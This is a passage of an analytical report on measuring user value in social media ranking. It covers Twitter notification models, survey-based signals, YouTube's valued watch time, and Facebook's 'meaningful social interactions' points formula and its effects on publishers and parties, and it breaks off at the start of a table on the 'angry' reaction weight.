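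An invented example shows how the anchor works. It simplifies the real system by assuming that users can reach a tweet only by clicking. Suppose an algorithm selects 100,000 notifications, and the designer starts by assuming that users value half of them. Users click on 22,500. When Twitter sends notifications at random, users click on 15 per cent, and the designer assumes that they value none of these. If users also click on 15 per cent of the 50,000 unvalued notifications the algorithm selected, those account for 7,500 clicks, and the other 15,000 come from valued notifications. A click therefore raises the probability that the user values a notification from 0.5 to 15,000 ÷ 22,500, or about 0.67.

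Now the anchor comes in. Suppose that 600 of the people who clicked also chose "See less often". By assumption they all belong to the 7,500, so an unvalued notification that draws a click has an 8 per cent chance of drawing the anchor too. Suppose also that 3,500 people replied, and that 40 of them chose "See less often". Since 40 is 8 per cent of 500, about 500 of the replies were to unvalued notifications and 3,000 to valued ones. That makes the chance of a reply 3,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.06, when the user values the notification, and 3,500 ÷ 100,000, or 0.035, overall. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probability:

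P(valued | reply) = P(reply | valued) × P(valued) ÷ P(reply) = 0.06 × 0.5 ÷ 0.035 ≈ 0.86

Everyone who replied had to click first, so the click adds no information once the reply is known. Treating the two as independent evidence and multiplying their effects would wrongly give 0.92. The model needs a map of such dependencies, called a Bayesian network.

The researchers fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. They compared three networks: one that treats all behaviours as independent given value, one that includes the required steps, and a full one that also links clicking or opening a notification to "See less often". The table gives the estimated probability of value after each behaviour, starting from a probability of 0.5.

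| Behaviour | Independent | Required steps only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |

The zeros replace negative probabilities, which suggest that the independence assumption was badly wrong. In the middle column, a click lowers the probability of value. Milli and colleagues traced this to users who opened a tweet, probably to find out what it was, before rejecting it. Once they added the missing link, the estimates looked sensible. The full network could also distinguish circumstances that a weighted sum would treat the same. A long stay in the app after opening a notification from the phone's home screen gave a probability of 0.906, compared with 0.641 after a click inside the app, where the user already was.

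They checked the estimates qualitatively, against their own expectations, for example that a retweet should indicate more value than a click. They did not compare the estimates with users' own accounts of what they valued, although they recommend doing so. Because they added the last link after seeing implausible results, the plausibility of the final column is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

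The assumption about random notifications is also doubtful. If the existing algorithm had learned to attract clicks in ways unrelated to value, the model would count the extra clicks as evidence of value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the step a heuristic. The anchor has a similar weakness, since someone may value one notification and still want fewer like it.

### Separating utility from engagement

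Agarwal and colleagues try to infer utility, meaning benefit by the user's own long-term goals, from a different behaviour, whether people come back. In their model, each visit raises the rate at which a user returns through an impulsive effect that fades quickly and a utility effect that fades slowly. If, to use invented figures, the impulsive effect halved every six hours and the utility effect every two weeks, then after three days less than a thousandth of the impulsive effect would remain, compared with 86 per cent of the utility effect. Returns after a few days would therefore mostly reflect utility.

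The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects. In tests on synthetic data, recommendations based on the estimated utility served users much better than those based on engagement. But the model excludes long-term addiction, in which people return whether or not they benefit, so a user who came back every day for a year out of habit and regretted it could look satisfied.

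Anwar and colleagues add ratings to the behavioural data. They call an item's real benefit to a user "enrichment" and its immediate pull "temptation". Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but they assume that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people reflect more when they rate. Comparing ratings with choices can then separate the two.

The best recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise do. Suppose a user tempted by online gambling gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75 when choosing, and reverses these weights when rating. The scores for enrichment and temptation are invented.

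| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 8 | 7.25 | 5.75 |
| Gambling | 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 |

A recommender that follows ratings offers a lecture, and the user leaves to gamble. The proposed system instead offers a popular science show, which the user watches. For a student who should be revising for an exam, the system might recommend something dull, or nothing.

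In simulations with 1,000 users, this method beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone. Click-based recommenders did better than rating-based ones when the platform's content was more enriching than the alternatives, simply because they kept people on the platform. When the alternatives were more enriching, both kinds mostly drew people away from them.

A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but Anwar and colleagues simulated the clicks and used their own model to generate the users' choices. No real person chose a film from the system's recommendations, so the researchers go too far when they say the test proves that the method works for "consumption of real items by real users".

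## User satisfaction: asking people

Anwar and colleagues use ratings because they expect people to reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it. A company can collect such ratings with a survey, but it must first decide which kind of satisfaction to ask about.

Suppose a man watches videos of fishing mishaps until one in the morning. He laughs at each one and would give it five stars if asked as it ended, so his satisfaction in the moment is high. The next day he thinks the evening was rather dull, so his satisfaction on reflection is low. Regret compares what he did with what he could have done instead, so he may not regret the dull evening if he had nothing better to do. But if he had promised to help his daughter with her homework, he might regret even an evening he remembers as great fun. Satisfaction with life is his judgement of his life as a whole, and one evening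 of videos hardly affects it.

Which of these a company measures depends on what it asks about and when. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish item-level surveys about a particular post or video from user-level surveys about a person's overall experience or attitudes. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. An item-level question asked right after a video mostly captures the user's reaction in the moment. Some platforms instead wait until the start of the next session to ask about the previous one, so that users have had time to reflect. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that invites people to reflect while they are still scrolling and uses their reflections to adjust the feed.

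### From an answer to a ranking score

Platforms cannot ask about every item, so they ask about a few and predict the rest. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample some impressions at random. (An impression is one showing of one item to one person.)
2. Ask the people who saw those items a question, such as "Is this post worth your time?"
3. Train a model to predict the answers from data about the item, the user and the user's behaviour.
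4. Use the model to predict an answer for every candidate item, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

With a weight w for the survey, the score becomes:

ranking score = score from predicted behaviour + w × predicted answer

Suppose post A has a behaviour score of 1.2 and a 30 per cent chance of a "yes", while post B has a behaviour score of 1.0 and a 60 per cent chance. A ranks first if w is 0.5 (1.35 to 1.30), but B ranks first if w is 1 (1.6 to 1.5).

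Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the workshop paper, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that predicting people's survey answers "sounds ridiculous" but uses the same technology as predicting whether they will click. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item-level surveys.

The predictions are not very accurate. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the actual answers, so they account for about 4 per cent of the variation. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the model would pick the better-rated of two random posts about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But a ranker chooses from many more posts. If it picked the top ten of a thousand candidates by predicted answer alone, their actual answers would average about half a standard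 deviation above the mean. Some of the error also comes from the answers themselves, since the same person might give a different one tomorrow.

Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by subject, for example between cats and politics, so they might have to collect extra answers on subjects where it did badly.

### Missing answers

Suppose a video service records a billion impressions a day and surveys viewers about 100,000 of them, half for tutorials and half for pranks. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the viewers of each kind of video were satisfied. Of the tutorial viewers surveyed, 2 per cent answer, whether they were satisfied or not. Pranks annoy some people enough that they want to complain, so 3 per cent of dissatisfied prank viewers answer, but only 1 per cent of satisfied ones do.

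| Kind of video | Answers from satisfied viewers | Answers from dissatisfied viewers | Satisfaction in the survey | Actual satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 600 | 400 | 60% | 60% |
| Pranks | 300 | 600 | 33% | 60% |

The service gets 1,900 answers, or about one for every 526,000 impressions. Most videos get none. A model trained on these answers would rank tutorials above pranks, although viewers were equally satisfied with both.

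Asking ten times as many people would produce 19,000 answers with the same bias. Analysts often correct a survey by giving more weight to groups that rarely answer, such as younger viewers. That works if the young viewers who answer resemble those who don't, but it would not work here because satisfaction affects who answers.

Behavioural data has a selection problem too, since a small share of users often accounts for most of the likes and comments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore count random sampling as an advantage of surveys. But people decide whether to answer, so the responses may still be unrepresentative.

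### YouTube's path to surveys

Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building YouTube's recommendation system, told its history in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog. The company at first treated a click as a strong sign of satisfaction, but in 2011 it recognised that people often clicked on a video without really watching it. It added watch time to the system in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company accepted the loss because it thought watch time was closer to what viewers valued.

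Goodrow then saw that watch time had the same fault others had found in clicks. He had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it defines "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that the viewer gives four or five stars. If someone watches a 40-minute video and gives it three stars, then watches a 10-minute video and gives it five, watch time is 50 minutes but valued watchtime is 10. A model predicts the ratings that viewers would have given if asked. YouTube tests the model on real ratings kept out of its training data, but Goodrow does not report how accurate it is.

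Valued watch time still undervalues short, useful videos, just as dwell time undervalues short, useful articles. The cut-off is also abrupt, because an hour-long video adds nothing if the viewer gives it three stars but a full hour if they give it four.

YouTube had earlier accepted a short-term loss in watch time when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. In a 2017 book that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Goodrow said that watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group without the change. His 2021 post mentions only a gain of 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. In both accounts, the change eventually increased watch time. The result is better evidence for waiting out a short-term loss than for using surveys, since YouTube identified the videos with a classifier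 and not viewers' ratings.

By 2019 the company was looking for a broader measure. The Star's *To answer critics, YouTube tries a new metric* (2019) described two new internal metrics. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including time reading and writing comments, and the other was "quality watch time". Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had not yet decided how quality watch time would work.

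YouTube can override clicks, watch time and survey answers for the sake of what it calls responsibility. Goodrow points out that a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still does not want to recommend it. Tubefilter (2021) reported an interview in which he also told creators that satisfaction comes second to responsibility.

YouTube has continued to describe its system in these terms. In a 2025 interview covered by Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube discussed satisfaction, which the company gauges with surveys and other feedback as well as clicks and watch time. In early 2026, a YouTube help page gave the recommender two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximize "long-term viewer satisfaction." By June, YouTube's *Recommendations* page listed satisfaction surveys among the things the company uses to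 understand viewers. However, a star rating given right after a video is better evidence of satisfaction in the moment than of long-term satisfaction.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that the company aims to maximise "unregretted" time. This aim is attractive because it excludes time that users wish they had spent differently. But to measure regret, X would have to ask people about it or infer it from actions such as muting an author, which people may also take for other reasons. It is unclear whether X has ever published such a measurement.

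*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users, labelling the basic human values that posts expressed and relating them to how much the algorithm amplified each post. The title describes the feed as misaligned with users' own stated values, but such misalignment doesn't show how people felt after using the feed.

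The most direct comparison between ranking and users' wishes dates from February 2023. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This baseline already reflected users' choices about whom to follow.

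Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one. Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the baseline. For political tweets, they rated it 0.18 standard deviations lower. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference for political tweets would be fairly small, equivalent to about 7 in every 100 answers changing from "yes" to "no". Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, a clear improvement by that measure, but one that the survey answers barely reflected.

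The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and, among political tweets, more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (−0.17). Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the roughly twenty tweets they had collected, choosing the ten with the best answers and breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement-based timeline, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship. It also contained less hostility between political camps, but nearly all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Partisanship fell mainly because the new timeline included fewer tweets from the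 reader's political opponents, so choosing tweets this way would also show people less of what the other side thinks.

One small change, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, seemed to help with this. Hostile content fell sharply, and readers did not see more tweets from their own camp.

The third timeline may look better than a real system would, because it used people's actual answers. A platform would have to predict them, perhaps with a correlation of only 0.2. On the other hand, the engagement algorithm had picked about half of the twenty tweets, and a platform could search thousands for civil posts from the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The study covers one moment, so it cannot show whether people would have liked the alternative timeline after a month or whether writers would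 have changed what they posted.

### Honest answers and useful questions

Economists who rely on revealed preference can object that an answer costs nothing, so people may describe the viewers they would like to be. This objection shows that survey answers contain errors, but not that behaviour is better evidence. Impulse distorts clicks, and self-image distorts answers. A designer who uses both can expect some of the errors to cancel, because they have different causes. Nor did the Twitter users give uniformly respectable answers. If they had mainly wanted to look fair-minded, one would expect them to have rejected tweets that attacked the other side, and the timeline built from their answers contained about as many of those as before. (Some of them may have thought such attacks perfectly respectable.)

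Wording can reduce the problem. Participants in the workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made users angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Researchers have long used the second kind of question when they expect people to be unwilling to admit something about themselves. Participants also complained that almost everyone chooses 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good posts from excellent ones. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly positive answers, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

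Another remedy is to give people a financial reason to answer truthfully. Researchers can ask people how much money they would need to give up Facebook for a period, then draw an offer at random. Anyone whose price is no higher than the offer is paid that amount to deactivate their account. Someone who values the period at $40 but claims $60 would miss a $50 offer that was worth taking. If she claims $20, she might have to leave for $30, which is less than the period is worth to her. Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, records a valuation of this general type, in which a misleading answer brings no advantage, with 53,083 Facebook users. However, the method measures the value of a whole service and is far too cumbersome for rating single posts. It also doesn't rule out regret, since a person may demand a high price to give up a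 habit she dislikes.

Companies can also choose the question to get the answer they want. Cunningham (2023) argues that platforms often limit sensitive content through proxies and prefer to justify this by appealing to what users want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Such a question may still produce a useful signal. But if the company chose it because the answers agreed with its policy, those answers don't independently confirm the policy.

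### Satisfaction and retention

Companies hope that satisfied users will keep coming back, which they call retention. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves retention. In 2020, for example, researchers gave some users feeds in roughly chronological order for three months, and those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. Engagement already works well for the company, so a survey signal has to add something to it.

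There is little evidence that item-level surveys can increase retention. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey-prediction models correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys they ran did not, and the result depended on the wording and on how they defined retention. The paper's abstract states more firmly that such surveys can increase retention, yet the authors write in the body that they know of no clear public evidence for this. The platforms gave their accounts at a closed workshop, so outsiders cannot check them.

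There is better evidence that surveys change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Platforms can also let users volunteer an opinion. Few people change their settings, but more will click a small X on a post to hide it. When Facebook used these clicks to predict what users would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

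Overall attitudes are much harder to shift. Platforms at the workshop agreed that most ranking changes affected satisfaction with the product too little to detect reliably. Effects on broader measures such as well-being were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent but made no difference to general well-being. Platforms may still affect well-being despite such results, because an experiment that changes some people's feeds cannot capture what happens when publishers respond to a new ranking by changing what they write, which affects everybody.

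Recent experiments by outside researchers fit this pattern. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), participants installed a browser extension that either left their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds unchanged or applied one of five alternative rankers. The researchers found significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and active time, but not on well-being. Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feed algorithms. More diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

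WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* announced a study meant to let people's own feedback steer a large platform's ranking, which neither experiment did. Academics and non-profits worked with Meta employees on an experimental version of Facebook's feed that would respond to volunteers' feedback over several months. The collaborators do not appear to have published any results.

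### Predicting the long term from the short term

Product teams usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. They can later compare users who have the change with a holdout group who don't, typically over six to twelve months, but by then they have made the decision. To decide quickly, they need surrogates, which are short-term measurements that predict a long-term outcome. Doctors do something similar when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes.

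Analysts first use past records to estimate how the long-term outcome depends on the surrogates. They then run a short randomised experiment, measure the surrogates in both groups, and use the estimate to predict each group's long-term outcome. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the change. Suppose that past records at a video service give this formula:

chance of still using the service after a year = 0.30 + 0.02 × hours per week + 0.40 × share of videos rated 4 or 5 stars

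The service now tests a ranker that shows fewer tabloid videos. People with the old ranker watch 5.0 hours a week and rate 60 per cent of videos highly, so the formula predicts that 64 per cent of these people will still be using the service after a year. People with the new ranker watch 4.9 hours and rate 63 per cent of videos highly, which raises the prediction to 65 per cent. A team that tracked only hours would see a loss of 2 per cent and probably cancel the change.

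The formula can mislead in two ways. First, enthusiasts may give high ratings and stay for years whatever the service shows them. High ratings would then predict retention without causing it, and a ranker that raised ratings might not improve retention. Second, the new ranker may affect retention in ways the surrogates don't measure. If it raised ratings by recommending only familiar creators, viewers might get bored after six months, long after the test had ended.

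The results of a short test can be wrong. YouTube's watch-time results after three weeks were the opposite of those after three months. At Facebook, a random group of users got a feed ranked with fewer of the terms that penalise clickbait and other low-quality content. After one month they saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix how hard it is to persuade colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

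Long holdouts are the best check on a surrogate, but they are slow, and a company can use them to test only a few combinations of ranking weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise retention. Outsiders have even less information. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert working group, proposes that platforms disclose the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users.

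Retention is itself only a surrogate for benefit. Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That seems right for most people, but habit can be mistaken for satisfaction, as it can in Agarwal and colleagues' model. A company could choose a different long-term outcome, such as whether users say after a year that they are glad they spent the time, but it would need enough users to answer, including those who had left.

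## Facebook's points formula for meaningful interaction

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the site's main feed of posts, would favour posts from friends, family and groups. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that his product teams would shift their goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Staff had spent the previous weeks building a metric for this, called MSI. Outsiders learned the formula only in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents to American regulators and Congress. The documents number more than 1,300, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, and most public knowledge of MSI comes from journalists who quote them.

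### Two reasons for the change

Zuckerberg publicly justified the change on the grounds of well-being, relying on the hypothesis that interacting with friends is good for people while passive viewing may not be. He presented it as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. In late January he told investors (*META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*) that changes to video recommendations and other quality changes had already cut time on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, which is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Those changes also contributed to a loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada.

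The company talked less about its other reason, which was that users were becoming less active. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Original posts, such as a paragraph and photo about a dog that had died, had been declining for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams never really learned why the figures had fallen, though they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

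Concern for users' well-being and worry about falling comments are compatible motives. In an internal training video, an employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two motives call for different metrics. Counting all comments, even those in a quarrel, is enough to track a decline in commenting, but measuring well-being requires counting the interactions that help people.

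### One name for two measures

Facebook told investors on a call that it would measure meaningful social interactions by asking people. According to the explanation quoted in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020), a panel of thousands of people reported the most meaningful content they had seen, and the company would count the interactions, on and off Facebook, that people reported as meaningful. From this, Stray inferred that the survey was the metric and that a model predicted from past behaviour whether a post would lead to a meaningful interaction.

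The metric in the internal documents gave a fixed number of points to each like, comment or reshare, whatever the people involved thought of it. This points system could cover every user every day without asking them any questions, but it would miss interactions the panel could register, such as a conversation over dinner about a friend's photograph.

Facebook may well have used both, and it also used surveys to set the points. But an investor who heard in 2018 that meaningful social interactions had risen could reasonably have thought that more people were reporting them, when perhaps more people were only commenting. The 5 per cent fall in time spent came in the last quarter of 2017, before Facebook launched the points system, although Stray took it as a sign that the new objective substantially affected the ranking.

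### Setting the points in just over a month

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted the metric ready by the end of the year. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* quotes a note from 21 December in which staff asked how they could, in little more than a month, use "rigorous research and science" to decide what a like or a comment should be worth.

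Facebook began by surveying over 69,000 people in five of its largest countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the person resharing and that person's friends.

Staff also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to address the decline in posting, but it does not measure whether people find the feedback meaningful. A comment that provokes someone into posting a long rebuttal would score well because it led to another post. If comments got a high weight partly because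 they made people post more, that part of the weight measures their usefulness to Facebook, whether or not anybody found them meaningful.

Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, told Metz that the research seemed quite limited because the note did not mention asking people about the words or pictures in the posts. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that considerable internal and external research had gone into MSI and that the company had tested it three times on some users before launch.

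### What the formula counted

The points for the first half of 2018 were as follows.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant having at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A reshare or message also counted as significant if it included a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz also list a reply to an invitation, at 5 points. The two accounts of the RSVP may come from different versions of the formula.

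Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Neither account gives the multiplier for friends. If it was 1, a post with 30 likes and 2 significant comments from friends would earn 30 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 90 points. A post with 20 significant comments between strangers would earn 20 × 30 × 0.3 = 180 points.

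The table applies the formula to the quarrel, the condolence, the birthday greeting and the silent reader discussed earlier. It treats the former colleague as a friend and assumes that every comment in the quarrel has at least five different words. It gives short comments 15 points, which *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports was the value of a comment such as "yes" before a revision in 2020.

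| Case | Points |
|---|---|
| Forty comments in a quarrel between strangers | 40 × 30 × 0.3 = 360 |
| "Heartbroken", from a close friend | 15 |
| "Happy birthday!", from a former colleague | 15 |
| A man silently reads his sister's news | 0 |

A friend who commented with a single full stop would also have earned 15 points.

Even after the discount for strangers, a significant comment from a stranger is worth 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. The type of interaction can raise the points thirtyfold, from a like to a significant comment, while the relationship can raise them only a little more than threefold, from a stranger to a friend who counts fully. This is hard to reconcile with the survey, in which people cared more about the person than the type of interaction. For the relationship to have as much influence as the type, a close friend would need a multiplier of 9. Facebook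 may have given close friends a larger multiplier, but neither account mentions one.

Even a Facebook friendship was a doubtful indicator. In a May 2018 presentation that Gizmodo published, an employee argued that ranking had changed what it meant to add a friend. Because the feed hid posts that were unlikely to interest a user, the employee said, adding someone had almost no downside and came to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". Other employees disagreed in the comments.

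### From points to the feed

As a success metric, MSI added up past interactions so that staff could compare users who had a product change with users who did not. But Facebook had to rank posts before a user saw them. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed at the time, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and show those higher in the feed.

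This example uses the launch weights and invented probabilities, and leaves out the multipliers. A user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a cousin's baby photo, a 4 per cent chance of reacting with an emoji and a 1 per cent chance of writing a significant comment, so the photo's expected points are 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.70. For a post attacking a politician, the chances are 4, 6 and 3 per cent, and the expected points are 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.24. The attack ranks above the photo even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

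The real ranking score included much more than this formula. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook at times gave live video a weight as high as 600 to encourage people to use it. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but this made no practical difference to a post with a billion points.

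The metric and the ranker were separate, so staff could change one without the other. Leaving deleted comments out of the metric changes the figure managers use to judge a launch, but does not by itself change how any post is ranked. Removing a prediction from the ranker changes what people see the next time they open the app.

### Use rose, but ratings of the feed fell

By the company's own measures, the change mostly succeeded in 2018. Metz quotes an internal research note from November 2019 that called it "beneficial for most metrics". Likes and comments between users increased, as did daily users, revenue and the time people spent on their News Feeds.

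Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different account, based partly on tests from August 2018. They report that time on the platform declined, as Facebook had predicted, and that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Both accounts could be right about time, since News Feed is only one part of Facebook. They may differ on comments because a test compares the new ranking with the old one. If comments fell by 10 per cent under the old ranking and 4 per cent under the new one, the test would show an increase even though the total was still falling. Neither account reports that original posts recovered.

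The gains did not occur in every country, and they did not last. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the company balanced MSI with video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions, and that better ranking of public content would do more.

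Users were less satisfied than the usage figures might suggest. Data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. According to one memo, people found content from close connections more trustworthy and meaningful than content from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz write that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Stray's reconstruction treats well-being, the original justification, as unobserved because its effects occur outside people's use of Facebook.

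### Publishers and parties adapt

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly all white people supposedly make. Users shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The comments would have earned 144,000 points at the launch weights if all of them were significant and came from strangers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

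He had a stake in this because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook and its traffic had dropped by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own staff found something similar. They reported in a November 2018 memo that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments were more negative. This is a correlation, and shocking news could produce both the clicks and the negative comments. But a publisher who noticed the pattern would still have had a reason to post more shocking news.

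In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several European countries blamed the 2018 change for making politics worse and said they had already adapted to it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative, and said the algorithm was the reason. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They told the researchers that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

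Parties that have become more negative have a reason to blame an algorithm, so outside data is a useful check on their complaint. For a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of Poland's main parties. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before then. This is consistent with the complaint, but the opposition party Civic Platform seemed to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost an election, and the governing Law and Justice party posted more positive messages on its main page after 2018. Batorski also noted that much of the parties' online fighting happens away from their official accounts.

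The evidence from Spain is weaker. Hagey and Horwitz cite a digital security firm's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 per cent over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise without any change in ranking.

### Reshares and "downstream MSI"

Reshares worried Facebook's researchers more than anything else in the formula. The researchers noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. According to internal figures quoted by Social Media Today, 38 per cent of views of misinformation in link posts, and 65 per cent in photos, came after two reshares. For posts from Pages, the public profiles of organisations and public figures, about 20 per cent of views came after two or more reshares.

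One part of the ranker, called downstream MSI, encouraged chains of reshares. It raised a post in a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along the chain would comment on it or reshare it. A user with no interest in a rumour about vaccines might see it near the top of her feed because her friends' friends were likely to argue about it.

In early tests, lowering this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

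Facebook was more willing to intervene in countries where it feared violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan, describes a month-long test in most of the countries the company considered at highest risk, excluding the United States. Staff would compare three measures with a control group: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, demoting posts at a reshare depth of two or more, and removing the downstream term for posts on all topics. None of these measures requires judging individual posts. The team considered this approach easier to defend, and its classifiers for political content covered many of these countries poorly. The plan gives no results, but according to a comment beneath it, demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

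### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking "like" and showed a stronger emotional response. An employee asked whether this would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, and a colleague answered that it was possible.

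Under this theory, objecting to a post counted the same as being moved by it. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted a dislike button that he could use the angry face. The ranker would then show him more posts of the same kind. An employee noted in 2019 that people in Myanmar took a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult.

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
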